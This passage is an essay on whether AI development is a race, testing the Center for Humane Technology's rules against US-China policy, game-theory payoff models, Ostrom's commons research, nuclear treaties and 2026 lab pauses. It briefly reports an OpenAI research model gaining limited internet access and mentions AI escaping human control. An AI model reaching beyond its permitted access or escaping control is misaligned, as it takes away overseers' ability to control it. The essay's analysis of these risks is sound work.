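The claim about Chinese restraint soon went out of date, when Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public on 31 August 2023. The promise of full-speed research has a deeper problem, because if AI builds better AI, a lab can race without releasing anything. Everything METR measured was happening inside Anthropic. Slower public release would have protected teenagers on Snapchat, but it would not have stopped the loop of AI improving AI, which Raskin now fears most.

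The claim that release helps China has held up better, though some of the benefit now goes the other way because the best downloadable models are Chinese. These models are some months behind the strongest American ones, and how they got so close is in dispute. American labs have accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If distillation explains much of the progress, every public release helps competitors catch up, much as Harris and Raskin warned. Leads would also shrink, making it less valuable to win the race unless the winner keeps its best models private.

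Several specialists doubt that the United States and China are in the same race. CHT invited two of them, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and the journalist Karen Hao, to discuss the question in *The AI ‘Race’* (2023). Hao had reported with Sha Hua that American moves to cut research ties with China threatened America's own progress. Ding argues in CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025) that technological leadership comes from spreading a technology through the economy, and that people pay too much attention to who makes the next breakthrough. He also thinks, according to Lawfare, that China is much worse at spreading technology than mainstream accounts imply. If Ding is right, winning the race to a breakthrough by a few months matters less than the companies suppose.

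Selina Xu, a technology analyst, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describe Chinese policy in similar terms in a 2025 Center for Humane Technology episode. Xu points out that China's national "AI Plus" plan directs officials to put AI into factories, science and government, and never mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans in all areas. Sheehan adds that American export controls have left China short of advanced chips, and that a government secretly hoarding them for one giant project would be unlikely to tell every province to use them up on local applications. He does not rule out a hidden programme, and he says that DeepSeek's founder does believe in general intelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same point about goals in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, and says it is hard to call this a race.

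Even if the United States and China have different goals, an American lab that cuts its safety testing for fear of China is racing, whether or not anyone in China is competing with it. Competition inside China can also be fierce. Xu says the word she hears most there is "involution", which means competition so excessive that it defeats itself. She says it has spread from electric cars to chatbots. The second rule seems to describe companies within each country better than it describes the two governments.

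### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

If a mistaken belief can start a race, people who announce a race may help to start it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this objection in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warning that the language of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make cooperation harder, even if no race was under way. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing America to superintelligence, and that acting on the story could make it true. Grace similarly found in 2022 that the idea of a race was "much stickier than alternatives", even where the incentives do not support it.

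Harris knows the danger and has given a good example of it. He opened the 2025 episode with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when an American government report warned that the Soviet Union had built a huge nuclear arsenal. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap and then accelerated American weapons production. Harris says the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles at the time, not the hundreds the report had claimed. He also criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for saying publicly that American labs had more computing power than DeepSeek and would use it for self-improving AI, because a rival who hears that has a reason to take the same risk.

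CHT's purpose is different from Kennedy's. In the Making Sense interview, Harris calls the need to beat China a "false illusion" and says America built social media first but governed it badly. Raskin compares calling a race inevitable to "casting a spell", because people who think nothing can be done do nothing. The objection has little force for AI companies, because Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were reacting to one another before CHT gave its talk.

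The criticism has more force against CHT's treatment of China and the wording of the rule. In the talk, Harris and Raskin told their audience that they too did not want to lose to China, and offered slower release as a way to "maintain your lead". They thereby accepted the contest and argued only about tactics. The rule that power "will start a race" is also a claim of inevitability, which Raskin warns against. "Can start a race" would be more accurate and would allow for exceptions such as germline editing. CHT relies on the third rule to turn the alarm into a reason for restraint, but someone who accepts the second rule and doubts that rivals can ever coordinate has a reason to develop the technology faster.

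## Rule three: a race without coordination ends in tragedy

Whether rivals can all hold back depends largely on what each would gain by going ahead while the others wait. Harris and Raskin did not work this out in the talk, but a small example shows how much that gain matters.

### Two labs and a prize

In this example with invented numbers, two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one is fast, it gets 80 and the careful lab gets 20. Being fast also risks a disaster that would reduce each lab's payoff by L. The chance of disaster is 10% if one lab is fast and 15% if both are. The expected payoff is therefore 80 − 0.10L for a lab that is fast alone, 20 − 0.10L for its careful rival, and 50 − 0.15L for each lab if both are fast.

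| One lab's expected payoff | L = 200 | L = 400 | L = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs are careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It is fast, its rival is careful | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| It is careful, its rival is fast | 0 | −20 | −60 |
| Both labs are fast | 20 | −10 | −70 |

When L is 200, a lab does better by going fast whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore go fast and get 20 each, although they would get 50 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits the third rule. A promise to be careful is unreliable because each lab gains by breaking it, but a fine of more than 20 for going fast would make being careful the better choice for a lab whatever its rival does.

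When L is 400, each lab prefers to be careful if the other is careful and fast if the other is fast. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The labs need good reason to trust each other, but they don't need fines. When L is 800, each lab does best by being careful whatever the other does, so the race stops without any agreement.

In *The AI Doc*, an October 2026 Democracy Now! interview, Harris said that the race changes once the fear of everyone losing outgrows the fear of "me losing to you". In the example, moving fast always gains a lab 30 of the prize. Against a careful rival, it also adds 0.10L to the lab's expected losses, which outweighs the gain once L passes 300. Against a fast rival, it adds only 0.05L, because the rival has already created much of the danger, so L has to pass 600. Between 300 and 600, Harris is right only about labs that trust each other to be careful. Two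 labs that both dread a disaster can therefore still race, which may be why people who run AI companies warn of catastrophe and keep building.

Both labs also have to be worried enough. If one lab puts its loss at 200 and the other at 400, the less worried lab goes fast whatever the other does, and the other's best response is to go fast too. L includes only the labs' own losses, while most of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on other people. The kind of liability CHT wants under its first rule would raise L, though no company can pay out more than it owns.

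Even in the prisoner's dilemma, two fast labs avoid disaster 85% of the time, so "will end in tragedy" is too strong for a single round. It is more plausible over repeated rounds, because if the labs run the same independent risk with every new model, the chance of at least one disaster passes 50% with the fifth model.

### More rivals and better information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a model in which the number of teams and what they know about each other can vary. Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When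 *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. The two balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

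| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity makes disaster more likely, and so do more teams, usually. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas one who knows nothing has less reason to. But more knowledge doesn't always add risk. When enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% for two teams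 and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner and a disaster that hurts everyone equally, so their model cannot show that AI development has either feature. It does show that teams can end up in great danger without being malicious or stupid. The result about information complicates any agreement because, as they concede, rivals who know nothing about each other can hardly trust each other. Inspectors might get around this by reporting whether a lab is keeping its safety commitments without revealing how capable its models are.

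### Shared pastures

The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel (2023) writes in *Mental model* that "arms race" is the wrong way to picture AI. She prefers the "tragedy of the commons", a problem she says people already have solutions for. The phrase comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will each keep adding cows until they ruin it.

Hardin's pasture is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, so describing the AI race as a commons does not improve anyone's incentives. Clemson News' *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* applies the same logic to AI companies. If some of them pause, the others profit by carrying on and still share in the benefits of safer AI. Samuel's comparison is useful mainly because social scientists have spent decades studying real commons, many of which have lasted.

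The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for that work. You On AI Field Guide's *Elinor Ostrom* lists cases she studied, including Swiss villages that have managed meadows jointly since 1517 and tribunals in Valencia that settle irrigation disputes every Thursday. In the village of Törbel, farmers could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter, a limit that any neighbour could check. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeat offences. She also described failures, such as Turkish fisheries where rival groups of boats competed and nobody could enforce a limit.

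The You On AI Field Guide overstates Ostrom's result when it credits her with "demolishing the logic itself". The villagers she studied avoided the tragedy Hardin predicted by using rules and fines to change the payoffs. Those rules and fines are a form of coordination, so the villagers' success is consistent with a rule about what happens without it. Their success does show that rivals can sometimes hold back, which someone might wrongly rule out on the basis of the second rule, and that coordination need not start with a treaty or a world authority.

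AI only partly meets Ostrom's conditions. There are few frontier labs, which helps, but a farmer can count a neighbour's cows much more easily than one lab can see what another is training. Overgrazed pasture also declines slowly and can grow back, so villagers could learn from their mistakes over generations, while labs may not get as many attempts.

### The nuclear precedent

In the Center for Humane Technology talk, Harris and Raskin cited nuclear weapons as an example of successful coordination. They said anyone who knew about the Manhattan Project in 1944 would have expected the world to end or every country to get the bomb. Instead, only nine countries have it, and governments signed test-ban treaties and created institutions such as the United Nations.

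The treaties did less than this suggests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not end the race. The three countries moved their tests underground, while France and China did not sign and kept testing in the open air for years. The world's stockpile roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. Later agreements helped bring it down to about 12,000 warheads, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

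A nuclear arms race and partial agreements have coexisted for decades without nuclear war. CHT can credit the agreements, while a sceptic can credit deterrence, which resembles the example with L at 800 because a country that expects retaliation has reason to hold back whatever anyone has signed. Luck also played a part. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. The absence of nuclear war does not prove that the danger was small, because even a 1% risk every year would leave a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one.

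Until its terms are defined, the third rule can be made to fit any outcome. If a race ends badly, the rivals failed to coordinate. If it ends well, a treaty or a hotline can be counted as coordination, and if it has not ended, the tragedy may still be coming. To make the rule testable, its defenders have to say in advance what would count as coordination and what would count as tragedy. If tragedy means only that all the racers end up worse off than they needed to be, the nuclear arms race was arguably a tragedy even without a nuclear war, since both superpowers paid for tens of thousands of warheads that left neither of them safer. That loss is real, but the talk's audience was worried about a different one.

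On the same definition, the race to the Moon is evidence against the rule. President Kennedy proposed a joint expedition with the Soviet Union in September 1963, but nothing came of it. Haste probably contributed to the deaths of three American astronauts and a Soviet cosmonaut in 1967. But the United States achieved its goal, and the race endangered few people outside the two programmes. The third rule should therefore apply only when one racer's haste also endangers the others, a condition CHT leaves out. The main dispute is whether AI meets that condition, and several of the people building it say it does.

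### Slowing release or slowing development

In the talk, Harris and Raskin proposed a negotiated slowdown of public deployment, but not of research. They wanted developers to show that a system was safe before releasing it, as the makers of aircraft and drugs must. They also suggested a televised discussion among lab heads, safety experts and civic leaders.

The Center for Humane Technology compared releasing AI to testing nuclear weapons above ground. The comparison is better than the Center seems to have realised, because countries kept testing weapons underground after the 1963 treaty banned above-ground tests, and AI labs could likewise keep racing in private if they stopped public releases.

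Amodei (2026) raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says slowing down in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point against pausing for safety research. But Harris and Raskin mainly wanted to act before society came to depend on the technology, and more time would have helped with that even with weak models.

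The sixth principle of the later Center for Humane Technology Roadmap goes further, calling for internationally agreed limits on how AI is "built and used", though it does not set a particular limit. It covers development as well as release and is addressed to governments as well as companies. CHT argues that runaway development is in no nation's interest, because AI that escapes human control, or escalates a conflict faster than people can respond, would destabilise the countries that built it. In terms of the example, CHT is trying to convince governments that L is large.

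Events in 2026 support the wider version. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Delaying a public launch would not have prevented that access. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which is close to what Harris and Raskin asked for in 2023. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

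### Whether one lab can stop the race

Harris and Raskin said that no single player could stop the race. Several labs have since tried to slow down, and the results mostly support that claim. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the company's leaders as saying that a later pause, in September, came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

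Anthropic's delay probably achieved very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect was small because Anthropic held back one training run while the rest of its research continued.

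Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this promise to have more effect. If the wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei wants required by law would gain only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

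Restraint can hurt a lab less than the second rule suggests. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its plans. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have been unworried because the sacrifice was so small.

A lab acting alone may also be able to prompt others to coordinate. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the wider plan. Within weeks, six AI companies had signed a White House accord, which Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* advocated similar steps. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through recruitment, because companies become more interested in a particular safety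 practice when people who turned them down say it was why they chose Anthropic.

Amodei is hardly neutral, and Karpf objects that the company winning the race should not set its pace. The accord is also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

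Still, Amodei's strategy makes sense in an assurance game. When L is 400 and one lab visibly commits to care, its rival gets 50 by being careful too and only 40 by racing, so one player can stop a two-player race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival does better by racing despite the commitment. The labs' public appeals for limits can't show which game they are in, because in both games every lab wants its rivals to be careful. A pause that sets a lab back is better evidence, especially if it lasts.

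OpenAI made such an appeal in November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen the limits as safety techniques improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by a model's perplexity before the later stages of training. Perplexity reflects how well the model predicts the next fragment of text. Labs would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone.

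Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each lab calculates this score on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. According to The Rupture Brief, he also warned that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". His example was two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same pretraining score, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index. A lab could therefore respect Pachocki's limit and keep racing, much as the nuclear powers did under the test ban. In his post, Kaplan supports outside evaluators, whom neither OpenAI essay mentions. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, a comparable score would have its own drawback, because each lab would know exactly how close its rivals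 were.

Even labs that want to coordinate may not be able to do so on their own. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A government can stop every lab on its territory, which no company can do, but it faces the same coordination problem with other governments. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. Amodei supports safety talks with China but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.
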